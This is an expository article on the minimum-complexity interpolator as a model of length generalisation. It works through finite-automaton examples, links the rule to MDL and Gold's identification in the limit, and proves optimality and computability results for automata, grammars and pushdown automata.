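# Choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data as a way to generalise to longer inputs

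## What does it mean to choose the simplest hypothesis that fits?

The minimum-complexity interpolator is a learning rule that takes a finite set of labelled examples and returns the simplest hypothesis that agrees with all of them, under some fixed measure of simplicity. The rule is a precise form of Occam's razor, and theorists use it to study length generalisation, or whether a learner that has seen only short inputs can label longer ones correctly. For example, a learner might see every string of up to ten symbols, each labelled by whether it belongs to some unknown set, and then have to label strings of a thousand symbols.

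Much of the current interest comes from language models. Chen, Ma and Li (2025) observe in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* that long sequences are rare and take a lot of computation to train on, while documents, code and written-out reasoning often run past the training length. Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, length-generalise on some algorithmic tasks and fail on others. To find out what is possible in principle, Chen and colleagues replace the trained network with the minimum-complexity interpolator and give it unlimited computing time. This lets them avoid analysing the dynamics of gradient descent, which is hard even for two-layer networks. They can then ask how long the training strings must be before the simplest hypothesis that fits is also the right one.

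### Why the labels do not settle it

A string is a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed alphabet, here $\{0,1\}$. Its length is $|x|$, and the empty string $\varepsilon$ has length 0. A language is any set of strings or, equivalently, a function that labels every string 1 if it is in the set and 0 if it is not. The target $f^*$ is the language that produced the training labels. In the basic set-up the learner sees every string up to a cut-off length $N$, with no gaps and no errors:

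$$D_N(f^*) = \{(x, f^*(x)) : |x| \le N\}.$$

With a two-symbol alphabet, this training set contains $2^{N+1}-1$ strings, which is 7 for $N=2$ and 2,047 for $N=10$. An interpolator is a hypothesis that agrees with every label in the set.

There are always infinitely many interpolators, and they disagree about every string longer than the cut-off $N$. Take any language that fits the data and flip its label for one such string $w$. The new language fits the data equally well. So for every such $w$, the languages that fit come in pairs that differ only in how they label $w$. Considering only languages that some finite machine can recognise does not help, since one can always build a single exception into such a machine.

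Exceptions tend to make a hypothesis more complex, though. Suppose every string up to length 999 has label 0. The empty language fits, and so does the language whose only member is one particular string of length 1,000. The simplest kind of machine, a finite automaton, needs one state for the empty language. It needs 1,002 for the other: 1,001 to track how much of the string has been matched, from none to all of it, and one for failure. A learner that prefers fewer states will therefore choose the empty language, even though both languages fit the labels.

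### Writing languages down

A learner's output has to be finite, so it outputs a description of a language. Each description $p$ is a finite string of bits. An encoding system consists of a format for these descriptions and a procedure $R$ that turns each one into a program that labels strings. Chen and colleagues require this program to halt with a 0 or a 1 on every input, and they map any ill-formed description to the empty language. The halting requirement excludes "all computer programs" as a format, because no procedure can separate the programs that always halt from those that sometimes run forever. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues call much the same thing a "representation scheme" in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026).

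One standard format is the deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. It consists of a finite set of states $Q$, a start state $q_0$, a set $F$ of accepting states, and a transition function $\delta$ that gives the next state for each pair of current state and input symbol. The automaton reads a string once from left to right and labels the string 1 if it finishes in an accepting state. For example, two states are enough for the language "contains an odd number of 1s": Even, the start state, and Odd, the accepting state. A 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it. On the input 1101 the automaton passes through Odd, Even, Even and Odd, so it accepts.

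A finite automaton has no memory except its current state, and this limits what it can recognise. No DFA recognises the strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, since the count of 0s has no upper limit and the number of states does. A context-free grammar, or CFG, can describe this language. It has a finite set of nonterminal symbols, which are placeholders, and a finite set of rules for replacing a placeholder with a sequence of symbols. A string belongs to the language if some series of replacements leads from the start symbol $S$ to that string. Two rules suffice here:

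$$S \to 0S1, \qquad S \to \varepsilon.$$

Applying the left-hand rule twice and then erasing $S$ gives $S \Rightarrow 0S1 \Rightarrow 00S11 \Rightarrow 0011$. Deciding whether a grammar generates a particular string is a routine computation, so grammars meet the halting requirement.

A complexity measure $C$ assigns a natural number to each description. The default choice is the description's length in bits. For DFAs, Chen and colleagues count states, which is close to counting bits because an automaton with $n$ states takes roughly $n \log n$ bits to write down. For grammars, they add up the total length of the rules, the number of nonterminals and the number of alphabet symbols. If the length of a rule includes the symbols on both sides of the arrow, the grammar above scores $5 + 1 + 2 = 8$.

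One language has many descriptions. Its complexity is that of the simplest one:

$$C(f) = \min_{p \,:\, R(p) = f} C(p).$$

Nothing stops anyone from writing the odd-number-of-1s language as an automaton with fifty states, but its complexity is still 2.

### The rule

With those pieces in place the minimum-complexity interpolator takes one line. From the training set it returns

$$\hat p \in \arg\min_{p} \; C(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(p)(x) = f^*(x) \ \text{ for all } |x| \le N.$$

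A hypothesis that gets even one label wrong is rejected, however simple it is. Complexity is used only to rank the hypotheses that fit all the data.

Chen and colleagues place mild conditions on $C$ that make the rule an algorithm. A program must be able to compute $C$ and list all descriptions in order of non-decreasing complexity, and only finitely many descriptions may have complexity at or below any given level. The learner tests each description in order against the training set and stops at the first that fits. It must stop because the list includes a description of the target.

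Li and Vitanyi (1989), in *Inductive reasoning and Kolmogorov complexity*, illustrate the principle with strings over a single symbol. The accepted examples are strings of one, three, five and nine 0s, and the rejected ones are the empty string and strings of two and six 0s. An automaton that only stores these seven examples fits them but gives no basis for predicting any other string. The smallest automaton that fits has two states and accepts every string with an odd number of 0s, so it makes a prediction for every length. Most people would probably make the same guess. It isn't guaranteed to be right, though, and for a slightly different target the rule makes the same guess and is wrong.

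### A worked example

Let the target be the set of strings over $\{0,1\}$ whose length leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. It contains every string of length 1, 4, 7, 10 and so on. A three-state automaton recognises it by counting in threes:

| State | Accepting? | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | no | B | B |
| B | yes | C | C |
| C | no | A | A |

An automaton's complexity is its number of states, and two automata count as the same if they differ only in their state names. As the cut-off grows, the rule's output changes as follows.

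| Cut-off N | Training strings | Fewest states that fit | Automata of that size that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (rejects everything) |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 1 ("odd length") |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 4 (the target among them) |
| 4 | 31 | 3 | 1 (the target) |

**Cut-off 2.** The empty string has label 0, the two strings of length 1 have label 1, and the four strings of length 2 have label 0. A one-state automaton gives every string the same label, so it cannot fit. With two states, the start state must reject, because of the empty string. Both transitions out of it must lead to an accepting state, which can only be the other one. Both transitions out of that state must lead back to the start, or some string of length 2 would end up accepted. The data have now fixed all four transitions:

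| State | Accepting? | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | no | B | B |
| B | yes | A | A |

This automaton accepts exactly the strings of odd length. It fits all seven training strings but fails at length 3, the first length beyond them, where it accepts strings that the target rejects. It is also wrong at lengths 4 and 5, right from 6 to 8, wrong from 9 to 11, and so on in blocks of three. The target needs three states, but the rule chooses a two-state automaton because two states are enough to fit the training data.

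**At cut-off 3**, the data also include the eight strings of length 3, all labelled 0. These rule out "odd length", the only two-state automaton that fit the shorter strings, so we must now consider automata with three states.

The start state A must again reject. Could both of the other states accept? Then A would be the only rejecting state, every string of length 2 would have to end there, and every string of length 3 would end in an accepting state, contrary to the labels. So there is one accepting state, B, and one more rejecting state, C. Both transitions out of A lead to B. Transitions out of B must lead to a rejecting state, and a transition back to A would send some string of length 3 to B, so both lead to C. From C, each of the two transitions may go to A or stay at C. The labels up to length 3 permit all four combinations:

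| From C on 0 | From C on 1 | Language | Strings of length 4 it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | the target | all 16 |
| A | C | like the target, but leaves C only on a 0 | the 8 whose third symbol is 0 |
| C | A | like the target, but leaves C only on a 1 | the 8 whose third symbol is 1 |
| C | C | exactly one symbol | none |

All four have three states, and the rule does not favour any of them, so a learner that works through a list returns whichever comes first. Depending on the ordering, it may return the target at this cut-off or "exactly one symbol", which mislabels every string of length 4, 7, 10 and so on. $N=3$ therefore cannot guarantee the target for every ordering.

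**Cut-off 4.** All sixteen strings of length 4 have label 1, and only the target accepts them all. Two of them, 0010 and 0000, would have been enough to rule out the rivals. The automaton that leaves C only on a 0 rejects 0010, because its third symbol is 1. The automaton that leaves C only on a 1 rejects 0000, because its third symbol is 0. "Exactly one symbol" rejects both. A string that two languages label differently is called a distinguishing string for them. For the rule to select the target, the training set must contain at least one string that distinguishes the target from each rival that is as simple or simpler.

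From here on the output never changes. An automaton that has already failed to fit the data still fails when longer training strings are added, and the target always fits because it produced the labels. Chen and colleagues prove that strings up to length $2c-2$ suffice for any target DFA with $c$ states, which matches the cut-off of 4.

An exhaustive search confirms all this. With the start state fixed, there are 2 ways to choose the transitions and accepting states for one state, 64 for two and 5,832 for three. Of the 5,832, eight fit the data at $N=3$. These are the four automata above, each counted twice because the names of the two non-start states can be swapped. Two fit at $N=4$, and both are the target.

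### Origins, and the link to description length

Chen and colleagues named the minimum-complexity interpolator in this setting, but the idea is about sixty years older. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed to predict how a long sequence of symbols continues by giving sequences prior probabilities. A sequence's prior probability depends on the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) print it, and shorter inputs count for more. This method favours simple explanations but doesn't choose just one, since every explanation that fits keeps some weight. No actual computer can carry it out, because the length of the shortest program for a sequence, its Kolmogorov complexity, is not computable.

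E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper on identifying languages in the limit describes a version that a computer can run. Gold's learner goes through a fixed list of hypotheses and always guesses the first one that fits the data so far. Under broad conditions, it eventually settles on the target. If the list runs from simple to complex, this learner is the minimum-complexity interpolator. Li and Vitanyi interpret Gold's method as a computable approximation to Solomonoff's. Yang and colleagues note that in 1978 Gold also studied minimal hypotheses for finite automata.

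In the same year Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, approached the matter from statistics. The number of digits needed to write down a series of observations depends on the model one assumes behind them, and Rissanen proposed choosing the model that makes the total shortest. This became the minimum description length principle, or MDL. In its two-part form, which Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls the "crude" version, one picks the hypothesis $H$ that minimises

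$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and $L(D \mid H)$ the number needed to describe the data with its help. For a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to data, the second term is $-\log_2 P(D \mid H)$, so the data cost few bits if the hypothesis made them likely.

Li and Vitanyi derive this sum from Bayes's rule, by which the probability of a hypothesis given the data is proportional to $P(D \mid H)\,P(H)$. Setting the prior $P(H)$ to $2^{-L(H)}$ and taking the negative logarithm turns the product into the two-part sum, apart from a term that is the same for all hypotheses. Minimising description length then means choosing the most probable hypothesis under a prior that favours short descriptions.

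For the languages considered here, $D$ is the set of labels, and the strings are already known. A language determines every label, so if it agrees with the whole training set, $P(D \mid H) = 1$ and the second term is 0. If it disagrees with even one label, $P(D \mid H) = 0$ and the second term is infinite. The sum is therefore finite only for interpolators, and for them it equals $L(H)$. Two-part MDL thus selects the minimum-complexity interpolator, with description length as the complexity measure.

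Chen and colleagues write, without qualification, that with program length as the measure their algorithm "is just the famous Minimum Description Length (MDL) algorithm". This equivalence requires hypotheses that leave no room for error. If a hypothesis can give some probability to labels it gets wrong, MDL may select one that makes a few mistakes but allows a shorter description. Grünwald's standard illustration is fitting a curve to scattered points. Some polynomial of degree $n-1$ or less passes exactly through any $n$ points with distinct horizontal positions, but MDL will usually select a polynomial of lower degree that misses the points slightly. The equivalence also requires complexity to be measured in bits, though counting states still works in the worked example if the code gives all automata of one size descriptions of the same length and larger automata longer descriptions.

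In regression theory, "minimum complexity" refers to the size of a function's coefficients, not the length of its description. In *Minimum complexity interpolation in random features models*, Celentano, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) look for the function that passes through every data point with the smallest penalty on its coefficients, typically a norm.

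## When is the rule guaranteed to recover the target?

In the worked example, the minimum-complexity interpolator matched the target at every cut-off from 4 onwards. Every target has some cut-off from which this holds, provided six conditions are met. Chen and colleagues build all six into their set-up.

| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The target has a description in the encoding system | No output can be correct |
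| Every description yields a program that halts on every string | The learner may wait forever for a hypothesis to label a string |
| A program can compute the complexity measure and list all descriptions in order of non-decreasing complexity | The rule still makes sense as a definition, but perhaps no program can carry it out |
| Only finitely many descriptions lie at or below each level of complexity | The rule may never get as far as the target |
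| Every label is correct | A single wrong label eliminates the target for good |
| The training set contains every string up to the cut-off | The data may lack the string that separates the target from a simpler rival |

Users can seldom verify that the target has a description. Suppose the target is the set of strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and the hypotheses are finite automata. At every cut-off, some automaton fits the data, because a large enough automaton can store any finite list of labels. But no automaton recognises the target. Every automaton the rule returns is therefore wrong about some longer string, and the rule replaces it once the cut-off reaches that string, so the output keeps changing forever.

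A richer encoding system would fix this case, but no encoding system can describe every language that a computer can decide. To see why, list all strings as $w_0, w_1, \dots$ and all descriptions as $p_0, p_1, \dots$, and let $g$ be the language that contains $w_i$ exactly when $R(p_i)$ labels $w_i$ with a 0. A program can decide $g$ because every $R(p_i)$ halts. But $g$ disagrees with each $R(p_i)$ about $w_i$, so no description in the system describes $g$.

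A complexity measure can easily break the requirement of finitely many descriptions per level. For example, a measure on automata could assign complexity 1 to every automaton that accepts only finitely many strings, and the number of states plus one to every other automaton. Suppose the target is the set of all strings, which has complexity 2. At every cut-off $N$, the finite language "all strings of length at most $N$" fits the data and has complexity 1, so the rule always returns some finite language and never the target.

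### Success in the limit

Gold's 1967 theorem, as Chen and colleagues state it, applies to every class of languages that has an encoding system. For each such class, there is a learner that returns a description of any target in the class at every cut-off $N \ge N^*$, where $N^*$ may depend on the target. Gold called this identification in the limit.

The proof is short. Let $p_0, p_1, p_2, \dots$ be a fixed list of all descriptions, and let the learner return the first one on the list that fits the data. Let $p_k$ be the first description of the target $f^*$. Each earlier description $p_j$, with $j < k$, describes some other language, so there is a string on which it disagrees with the target. Call the shortest such string $x_j$ and set

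$$N^* = \max_{j<k} |x_j|,$$

or $N^* = 0$ if $k = 0$. There are only finitely many $x_j$, so $N^*$ is finite. At any cut-off from $N^*$ upwards, the training set contains every $x_j$ and so rules out every description before $p_k$. No data can rule out $p_k$ itself, because the target produced the labels. The learner therefore returns $p_k$ at every such cut-off.

The argument works for any ordering of the descriptions, even a random one, as long as each description has only finitely many others ahead of it. Ordering them from simple to complex, as the minimum-complexity interpolator does, only affects how soon the learner succeeds.

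Gold asked for slightly more than Chen and colleagues do. In his model, which Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) survey in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, the learner receives an endless sequence of labelled strings that eventually includes every string, and it must succeed whatever their order. The same proof works, since each $x_j$ appears after finitely many steps. The labels matter a great deal, because learners that see only members of the language are much more limited.

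The theorem applies to finite automata, context-free grammars and finite-precision transformers, with or without written-out reasoning. In slides on the work, Chen and colleagues add the primitive recursive functions, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. Nearly every function that people actually compute is of this kind. In practice, transformers fall well short of this.

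Part of that gap may come from the size of $N^*$, which the theorem leaves open. Chen and colleagues point out that gradient descent could find the simplest interpolator every time and still appear to fail, if the cut-off it needed were longer than anyone could train on. An experimenter would then see no length generalisation, even though the limit theorem held.

### The shortest cut-off that works

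One would expect simpler targets to need shorter strings, so the natural measure of difficulty is a function of complexity. Let $\mathcal{F}_c$ be the set of languages with complexity at most $c$. The length complexity at level $c$ is the smallest cut-off at which every two different languages in this set have a distinguishing string:

$$\ell(c) = \min\{\, n : \text{for all } f \ne f' \text{ in } \mathcal{F}_c \text{ there is } x \text{ with } |x| \le n \text{ and } f(x) \ne f'(x) \,\}.$$

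Only finitely many descriptions lie at or below level $c$, so $\mathcal{F}_c$ is finite and so is $\ell(c)$.

For finite automata measured by number of states, $\ell(1) = 0$. One-state automata recognise only two languages, the empty language and the set of all strings, and these differ on the empty string. The worked example found four different three-state automata that agree on every string up to length 3, so $\ell(3)$ is at least 4. The $2c-2$ bound for automata gives at most 4, so it is exactly 4.

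This definition mentions no learner. To connect it with learning, let $N_A(c)$ be the smallest cut-off from which a learner $A$ is always right, whichever language of complexity at most $c$ is the target. Chen and colleagues prove that

$$N_{\text{mci}}(c) = \min_A N_A(c) = \ell(c),$$

where "mci" stands for the minimum-complexity interpolator. In other words, no learner can guarantee success below the length complexity, and the rule succeeds as soon as the cut-off reaches it.

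For the lower bound, take any cut-off $n$ smaller than $\ell(c)$. By the definition of $\ell(c)$, some two different languages $f$ and $f'$ in $\mathcal{F}_c$ agree on every string of length at most $n$, so their training sets $D_n(f)$ and $D_n(f')$ are identical. Any description the learner returns for this training set describes at most one of the two languages, so the learner is wrong if the other is the target. Hence $N_A(c) > n$ for every $n$ below $\ell(c)$, and so $N_A(c) \ge \ell(c)$.

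The argument requires only that $A$'s output depend on the data alone, so it still holds if $A$ has unlimited computing time. It also holds if $A$ is told the value of $c$, because $f$ and $f'$ are both consistent with that value. If $A$ is randomised, its probability of success is at most one half for at least one of the two targets.

For the upper bound, let the target $f^*$ have complexity at most $c$ and let the cut-off be $\ell(c)$ or more. The rule returns some description $\hat p$ that fits all the data. The target's own simplest description also fits, and the rule returned nothing more complex than that, so

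$$C(\hat p) \le C(f^*) \le c.$$

The language $R(\hat p)$ therefore belongs to $\mathcal{F}_c$, as does the target. If the two were different, some string of length at most $\ell(c)$ would distinguish them. That string would be in the training set, so $\hat p$ would have failed to fit the data. Therefore $R(\hat p) = f^*$. This holds however the rule breaks ties, because at this cut-off the training data rule out every other language that is as simple as the target or simpler.

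"Optimal" here refers to the worst case over all targets up to a given complexity. Another learner can do better on a single target. For example, a learner that always returns the automaton for "length leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3" recovers that language with no data but fails on every other language. The theorem holds for every complexity measure because the same measure ranks the hypotheses and sets the level $c$ used to judge the learner. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one measure over another.

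The theorem is useful in proofs because an upper bound for any learner, even one that works very differently from the rule, carries over to the rule. Chen and colleagues get their bound for automata this way, by analysing a learner that reconstructs the target's states directly.

### Knowing that the rule has succeeded

The rule's definition does not refer to $c$, so a user can run it without knowing how complex the target is, and it will still succeed by $\ell(c)$. A learner that knew $c$ would not need to find the simplest hypothesis. The upper-bound proof uses only the fact that the output has complexity at most $c$, so any interpolator within that limit would do. Minimising complexity keeps the output within the limit even when $c$ is unknown, because the target is always among the candidates and so the simplest candidate cannot be more complex than the target.

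Even when the rule recovers the target, the user may not be able to tell that it has. The complexity of the output doesn't help, because it is only a lower bound on the complexity of the target, and the user needs an upper bound. An output that has stopped changing can still be wrong. If the target is the first section's language with a single member of length 1,000, the rule returns the empty language at every cut-off from 0 to 999. A user would see the same wrong answer a thousand times in a row and have good reason to trust it. Lange and colleagues note that in Gold's model generally, it is undecidable whether a learner has reached its final hypothesis.

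The rule's guarantee is conditional. If $\ell(c) \le N$, then the output at cut-off $N$ is correct unless the target has complexity greater than $c$. For automata with a cut-off of 100, the bound $2c-2$ gives $c = 51$, so the returned automaton is correct unless the target needs 52 states or more.

Gold's paper also contains a stricter notion, finite identification, in which the learner must determine when its answer is correct. To adapt this notion to our setting, we let the learner either answer "pass" or return a description at each cut-off. For each target, it must return a description at one or more cut-offs, and every description it returns must be correct. This is possible for a few classes, such as the class of targets that contain exactly one string. There, the learner can pass until it sees a label of 1, then return a description of the set containing only that string.

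If the target can be any finite language, the learner can never commit to an answer without risking error. Suppose it commits to a finite language $L$ after seeing the labels of all strings up to length $N$. For any string $w$ that is longer than $N$ and not in $L$, the language $L \cup \{w\}$ is also finite and has the same labels up to $N$. If that language had been the target, the learner would still have returned $L$ and been wrong. The same argument applies to the regular and context-free languages, since both classes include all finite languages.

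More generally, a learner can commit at cut-off $N$ only if the target is the only language in the class that fits the data. Chen and colleagues state without proof that, conversely, the class has finite identification if every target eventually becomes the only language that fits. This is true for an idealised learner that can always tell which languages fit, but a computer program may be unable to tell that only one still does.

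The following class is a counterexample. For each Turing machine $M_i$, let $f_i$ be the language whose only member is the string of $i$ zeros. If $M_i$ halts after exactly $t$ steps, let $g_i$ contain that string and also the string of $i+t$ zeros followed by a 1. If $M_i$ never halts, let $g_i$ be the same as $f_i$. Programs that always halt can label strings for all these languages, and every target in the class is eventually the only one that fits the data. Suppose some program identifies the class finitely. Given the data for $f_i$ at longer and longer cut-offs, it must eventually commit to an answer, say at $N_i$. If $M_i$ halted after more than $N_i$ steps, $f_i$ and $g_i$ would be different languages with the same labels up to $N_i$, and the program's answer would be wrong for one of them. So $M_i$ halts within $N_i$ steps or not at all. Running $M_i$ for $N_i$ steps would therefore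 show whether it ever halts, but no program can solve the halting problem.

Recovery is easier to guarantee if the learner is given an upper bound $c$ on the target's complexity. For finite languages described by automata, if $c = 10$ states, a cut-off of 18 is sufficient. The rival $L \cup \{w\}$ is still finite, but an automaton that accepts a string $w$ of length 19 and only finitely many strings needs at least 21 states, so the bound excludes this rival.

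For this approach to work in general, the learner has to compute a cut-off from $c$. A function $B$ is a computable bound if a program can calculate $B(c)$, and $\ell(c) \le B(c)$, for every $c$. When such a bound exists, Chen and colleagues say the class admits non-asymptotic length generalisation. They show this is equivalent to finite identification with a complexity limit.

One direction is immediate. Given $c$ and data up to $N$, the learner passes if $N < B(c)$ and otherwise returns the output of the minimum-complexity interpolator, which is correct by the optimality theorem. Yang and colleagues describe essentially this procedure, in which the learner computes the cut-off before receiving the data. They relate it to exact learning with membership queries, where a learner may ask for the label of any string.

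In the other direction, suppose a learner $A$ identifies every target when given a limit on its complexity. To find a bound on $\ell(c)$, we go through every description $p$ of complexity at most $c$. For each, we generate the data for $R(p)$ at cut-offs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and note the first cut-off at which $A$, given the limit $c$, stops passing. Let $B(c)$ be the largest of these cut-offs. If two different languages in $\mathcal{F}_c$ agreed on all strings up to $B(c)$, then $A$ would commit to the same description for both and be wrong about one of them, contrary to assumption. So $\ell(c) \le B(c)$.

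### When a computable bound exists

The number $\ell(c)$ is finite for each $c$, but there may be no program that computes it, or even an upper bound on it, from $c$. Chen and colleagues relate this to the language equivalence problem, which is to decide whether $R(p) = R(q)$ for two given descriptions $p$ and $q$. They show that, under the conditions in the table on descriptions and complexity, a computable bound on the length complexity exists exactly when some program solves this problem, and they prove each direction by giving an algorithm.

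Suppose a computable bound $B$ exists. To decide whether $p$ and $q$ are equivalent:

1. Compute $c = \max(C(p), C(q))$ and then $B(c)$.
2. Run $R(p)$ and $R(q)$ on every string of length at most $B(c)$.
3. Answer "different" if they disagree on any of these strings, and "equivalent" if they agree on all of them.

A disagreement proves the languages different. If they agree on all strings up to length $B(c)$, they are the same by the definition of length complexity, since both have complexity at most $c$ and $B(c) \ge \ell(c)$.

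Now suppose instead that a program $E$ decides equivalence. To compute the length complexity at level $c$:

1. List the descriptions in order of complexity, and stop at the first one whose complexity exceeds $c$.
2. For each pair $(p, q)$ on the list, use $E$ to find out whether they are equivalent. If they are, skip the pair.
3. If they are not, try strings in order of length until $R(p)$ and $R(q)$ disagree, and record the length of that string.
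4. Return the largest length recorded, or 0 if there is none.

The search at step 3 always ends, because $E$ has already determined that a distinguishing string exists. The output is exactly $\ell(c)$. So if a program can calculate an upper bound on the length complexity, however loose, another program can calculate the exact value.

Without $E$, a program can still search for disagreements between all pairs at once. The longest distinguishing string found so far gives a lower estimate of $\ell(c)$, which eventually rises to the true value. But when the program has found no difference between a pair, it cannot determine whether their languages are the same or it has not searched far enough.

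The equivalence problem depends only on the encoding system, not on the complexity measure $C$. A computable bound therefore exists for either all or none of the complexity measures that meet the conditions, although its size can vary greatly between measures.

### Context-free grammars have no computable bound

Chen and colleagues apply this result to linear grammars, in which each rule has at most one nonterminal on its right-hand side. The grammar from the first section, with the rules $S \to 0S1$ and $S \to \varepsilon$, is linear. Chen and colleagues cite Baker and Book (1974), *Reversal-bounded multipushdown machines*, for the fact that the equivalence problem for linear grammars is undecidable, so linear grammars have no computable bound. Context-free grammars in general have none either, since including more grammars can only add pairs to distinguish.

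Baker and Book's main representation theorem explains why even such restricted grammars cause the problem. One can produce every set whose members a computer program can list by taking the strings that two linear context-free languages have in common and replacing each symbol with some fixed string, possibly an empty one. No program can decide whether such a set is empty, so none can decide whether two linear grammars have any string in common.

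A standard construction reaches the equivalence problem from the same starting point. It writes out the run of a Turing machine $M$, started on a blank tape, as a series of snapshots of the tape, coded in 0s and 1s, with every other snapshot reversed. Neighbouring snapshots then mirror each other, apart from the small change made by one step. A linear grammar builds strings from the outside in, so it can compare two mirrored positions. It cannot check a whole run, but it can generate every incorrect record, because a single error is enough to make a record incorrect. The error can be a snapshot in the wrong format, a wrong start, an ending in which $M$ has not halted, or two neighbouring snapshots that fail to match at some position. One can therefore write a linear grammar $G_M$ that generates every string except a correct record of a halting run.

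If $M$ never halts, there is no such record and $G_M$ generates all strings. If $M$ halts, $G_M$ generates all strings but one. A program that could decide whether $G_M$ is equivalent to the grammar

$$S \to 0S, \qquad S \to 1S, \qquad S \to \varepsilon,$$

which generates everything, would thus solve the halting problem.

The same construction shows how long the training strings have to be. When $M$ halts, the only string that distinguishes the two grammars is the record of the run, which is at least as long as the number of steps. The longest halting run among machines with $n$ states eventually outgrows every computable function of $n$, while the size of $G_M$ grows only modestly with the size of $M$. So any computable formula for the cut-off, such as $c^2$, $2^c$ or a tower of exponentials, is too short for some grammars of complexity $c$. On these grammars, the minimum-complexity interpolator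 would wrongly return "all strings", and by the optimality theorem every other learner also fails on one of the two languages.

Gold's theorem still holds for these targets, so each has a finite cut-off after which the rule is always right. But a learner for context-free grammars cannot determine when it has reached that cut-off, even given the exact complexity of the target.

The difficult targets in this construction are regular languages. A finite automaton can recognise "every string except $w$" with $|w|+2$ states. If complexity is the number of states, the bound $2c-2$ applies, and the required cut-off is about twice the complexity. A grammar can describe the same language in a few symbols when $w$ is the record of a short machine's long run. The cut-off that separates the language from "all strings" is the same under both measures, but it is astronomically large compared with the complexity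 of the grammar.

Yang and colleagues use the link with equivalence to get a similar negative result for C-RASP, a small programming language of counting operations used to model transformers.

### Deterministic pushdown automata have one

The context-free languages are also exactly the languages that pushdown automata can recognise. A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack, a memory in which it can add or remove symbols only at the top. To recognise a number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, it adds a symbol for each 0 and removes one for each 1. In general, a pushdown automaton may choose between several possible moves, but a deterministic one never has more than one available. Deterministic pushdown automata can recognise many context-free languages but not all. For example, they cannot recognise the even-length palindromes, because they cannot detect the middle of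 the string.

Sénizergues proved in 1997 that equivalence is decidable for deterministic pushdown automata, and Jančar (2010) gives a shorter proof in *A Short Decidability Proof for DPDA Language Equivalence via First-Order Grammars*. A program can also decide whether such an automaton accepts a given string, so the encoding system meets the halting condition. The length complexity therefore has a computable bound. In principle, a user who knows a limit on the size of the target can calculate how long the training strings must be to guarantee that the rule's answer is correct.

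The equivalence problem is solvable in principle but may not be solvable in practice, because the known bounds on its difficulty are very far apart. Jančar and Schmitz (2019), in *Bisimulation Equivalence of First-Order Grammars is ACKERMANN-Complete*, give the lower bound as P-hardness, meaning the problem is at least as hard as anything solvable in polynomial time. The upper bound, due to Stirling, is a tower of exponentials $2^{2^{2^{\cdot^{\cdot^{\cdot}}}}}$ whose height increases with the size of the automata.

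*On long words avoiding Zimin patterns* (2019) traces all the known upper bounds to one function, which measures how long a word can be before it must contain a certain nested pattern of repetitions. The paper proves that this function outgrows every tower of fixed height, even for words over two letters, so lowering the bound to such a tower would need a different kind of proof.

These figures are for the time it takes to decide equivalence, not the length of the shortest distinguishing string. A bound on the length gives a bound on the time, since one can test every string up to that length, but the reverse does not hold. For example, suppose a deterministic pushdown automaton has stack symbols $A_0, \dots, A_n$ and starts with $A_0$ on its stack. For $i < n$, it replaces $A_i$ at the top with two copies of $A_{i+1}$ without reading any input. When $A_n$ is at the top, the automaton removes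 it and reads a 0. It accepts once the stack is empty, so the only string it accepts consists of $2^n$ zeros. A fast algorithm can determine that this automaton accepts something and so differs from one that accepts nothing. But with $n = 30$, the shortest string that distinguishes them has more than a billion symbols. The length complexity is thus at least exponential in the number of stack symbols, and no learner can distinguish the two automata using only shorter strings.

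Linear grammars correspond to pushdown automata that can guess but switch only once from adding symbols to the stack to removing them. Their ability to guess makes equivalence undecidable, even with a single switch. Deterministic pushdown automata also have a stack but cannot guess. For those with any fixed number of switches, Sénizergues showed that equivalence is in coNP, so whenever two of them differ, there is a short proof of the difference that a program can check quickly.

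## How much data and computation do finite automata need?

The length complexity of finite automata with at most $c$ states is exactly $2c-2$. A target with ten states needs training strings of up to 18 symbols, and one with a hundred states needs strings of up to 198. These strings are short, but there are very many of them, and if some are missing, finding the smallest automaton that fits the rest becomes a hard search problem.

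### The upper bound

Chen and colleagues prove that $2c-2$ is enough by describing a learner that rebuilds the target's states from the labels. Suppose the target's smallest automaton has $c \ge 2$ states. Every state is then within $c-1$ symbols of the start, because the shortest route to a state never repeats a state.

Any two states also have a suffix of at most $c-2$ symbols that separates them, leading from one to an accepting state and from the other to a rejecting one. This follows from Moore's minimisation algorithm, which Berstel, Boasson and colleagues (2010) explain in *Minimization of Automata*. The algorithm begins with two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting states. In each round it splits every group whose members go to different groups on the same symbol. After $h$ rounds, two states share a group exactly when no suffix of length $h$ or less separates them.

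Each round depends only on the groups left by the previous round, so if one round splits no group, no later round will. Two states that still share a group at that point accept the same continuations, and the smallest automaton contains no such pair. The number of groups therefore starts at 2 and rises by at least one per round until it reaches $c$, which takes at most $c-2$ rounds.

The learner now makes a table with a row for every string $u$ of length at most $c$ and a column for every suffix $v$ of length at most $c-2$. The entry is the label of $uv$. Two strings lead to the same state exactly when their rows are identical, so each distinct row is a state. The row of $\varepsilon$ is the start state, a row is accepting if its entry for the empty suffix is 1, and on symbol $a$ the automaton goes from the row of $u$ to the row of $ua$. Strings of length $c-1$ already reach every state,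 and the learner needs one more symbol to read off the transitions. The longest string in the table therefore has

$$(c-1) + 1 + (c-2) = 2c-2$$

symbols. By the optimality theorem, the minimum-complexity interpolator needs nothing longer.

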